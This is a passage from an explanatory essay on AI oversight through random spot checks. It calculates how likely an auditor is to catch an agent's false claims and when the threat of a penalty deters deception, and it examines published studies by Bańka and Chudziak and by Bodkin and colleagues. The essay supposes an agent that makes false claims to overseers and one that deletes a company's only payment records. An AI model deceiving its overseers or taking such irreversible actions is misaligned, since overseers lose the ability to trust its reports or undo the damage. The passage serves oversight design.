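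Human skill may also decline. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to automate the junior work that trains people to become expert reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. If this happens widely, reviewers will find fewer faults per hour than they do now.

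### Spot checks

An overseer who can't check everything can check at random. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models an agent that must support each proposal with specific claims. An overseer audits a proposal with probability q, and in each audit she checks B of its claims, chosen at random.

Suppose an agent at the payments company attaches ten claims to every change, such as that the code gives up after five tries or that it can't alter customers' balances. The overseer audits half of all changes and checks three of the ten claims each time. If one claim is false, the chance that she catches it is

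0.5 × 3/10 = 0.15

If the agent makes one false claim in each of 20 changes, and the audits are independent, the chance that she catches at least one is

1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.96

She does this by checking an average of 1.5 claims per change instead of ten. Once she catches a fault, she can examine the agent's earlier work and fix the cause, so spot checks also help against recurring honest mistakes.

They can also deter deception. Let V be what the agent gains from a false claim that gets through, L what it loses if the overseer catches it, and p the chance of a catch. Leaving aside the cost of writing the claims, deception doesn't pay if

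p(V + L) ≥ V

When p is 0.15, the loss must be at least 5.7 times the gain. An agent with a long future in the job could easily lose that much, because being caught once might end all its later opportunities. But the condition assumes that the agent cares about such losses. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, the prospect of a preferred outcome did not lead models to write better, so it is unclear how strongly a penalty would influence them.

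A single irreversible action is different. Suppose the agent makes only one false claim, in a change that deletes the only copy of the company's payment records. The overseer has an 85 per cent chance of missing it, and no later audit or penalty can bring the records back. The threat of a penalty also won't deter an agent that expects to gain more from the deletion than anyone could take away from it. To catch the false claim 99 per cent of the time, the overseer would have to check all ten claims in at least 99 per cent of such changes before they take effect.

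She can check every claim in the irreversible changes if those changes are rare and she can recognise them. If they make up 26 of the 1,300 weekly changes, checking them fully and spot-checking the rest takes about 2,170 checks a week, compared with 13,000 for checking everything. She would easily recognise a command to delete and recreate a system as irreversible, but she might miss a small adjustment to how the software retries payments.

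Bańka and Chudziak tested their model with two AI agents, a trader who proposed deals and a risk manager who audited 30 per cent of them. When the manager checked one claim per audit, 0.6 per cent of the approved deals broke the rules, and when it checked all four, 1.0 per cent did. They take this as evidence that the threat of a spot check was enough to keep the trader honest. However, in their main experiment, bad approvals stayed below 1 per cent even without audits, so the trader may have had little tendency to cheat. The one-claim audits never found a fault, although 26 per cent of the full audits did. If the trader had behaved the same way in both cases, checking one claim in four should have exposed a fault in at least 6 per cent of audits. The trader may have behaved better when only one claim was checked, but it seems unlikely that the threat of one check would deter it more than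 the threat of four.

Bodkin and colleagues propose spot checks on the people who approve AI-written work. Independent auditors would select a piece of research or software at an AI company and question the people responsible for it, as examiners do at a thesis defence. If those people couldn't explain the work, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. If a quarter of the work would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 90 audits at a failure rate of 5 per cent and about 4,600 at 0.1 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend that, when failures are rare, auditors also look for warning signs.
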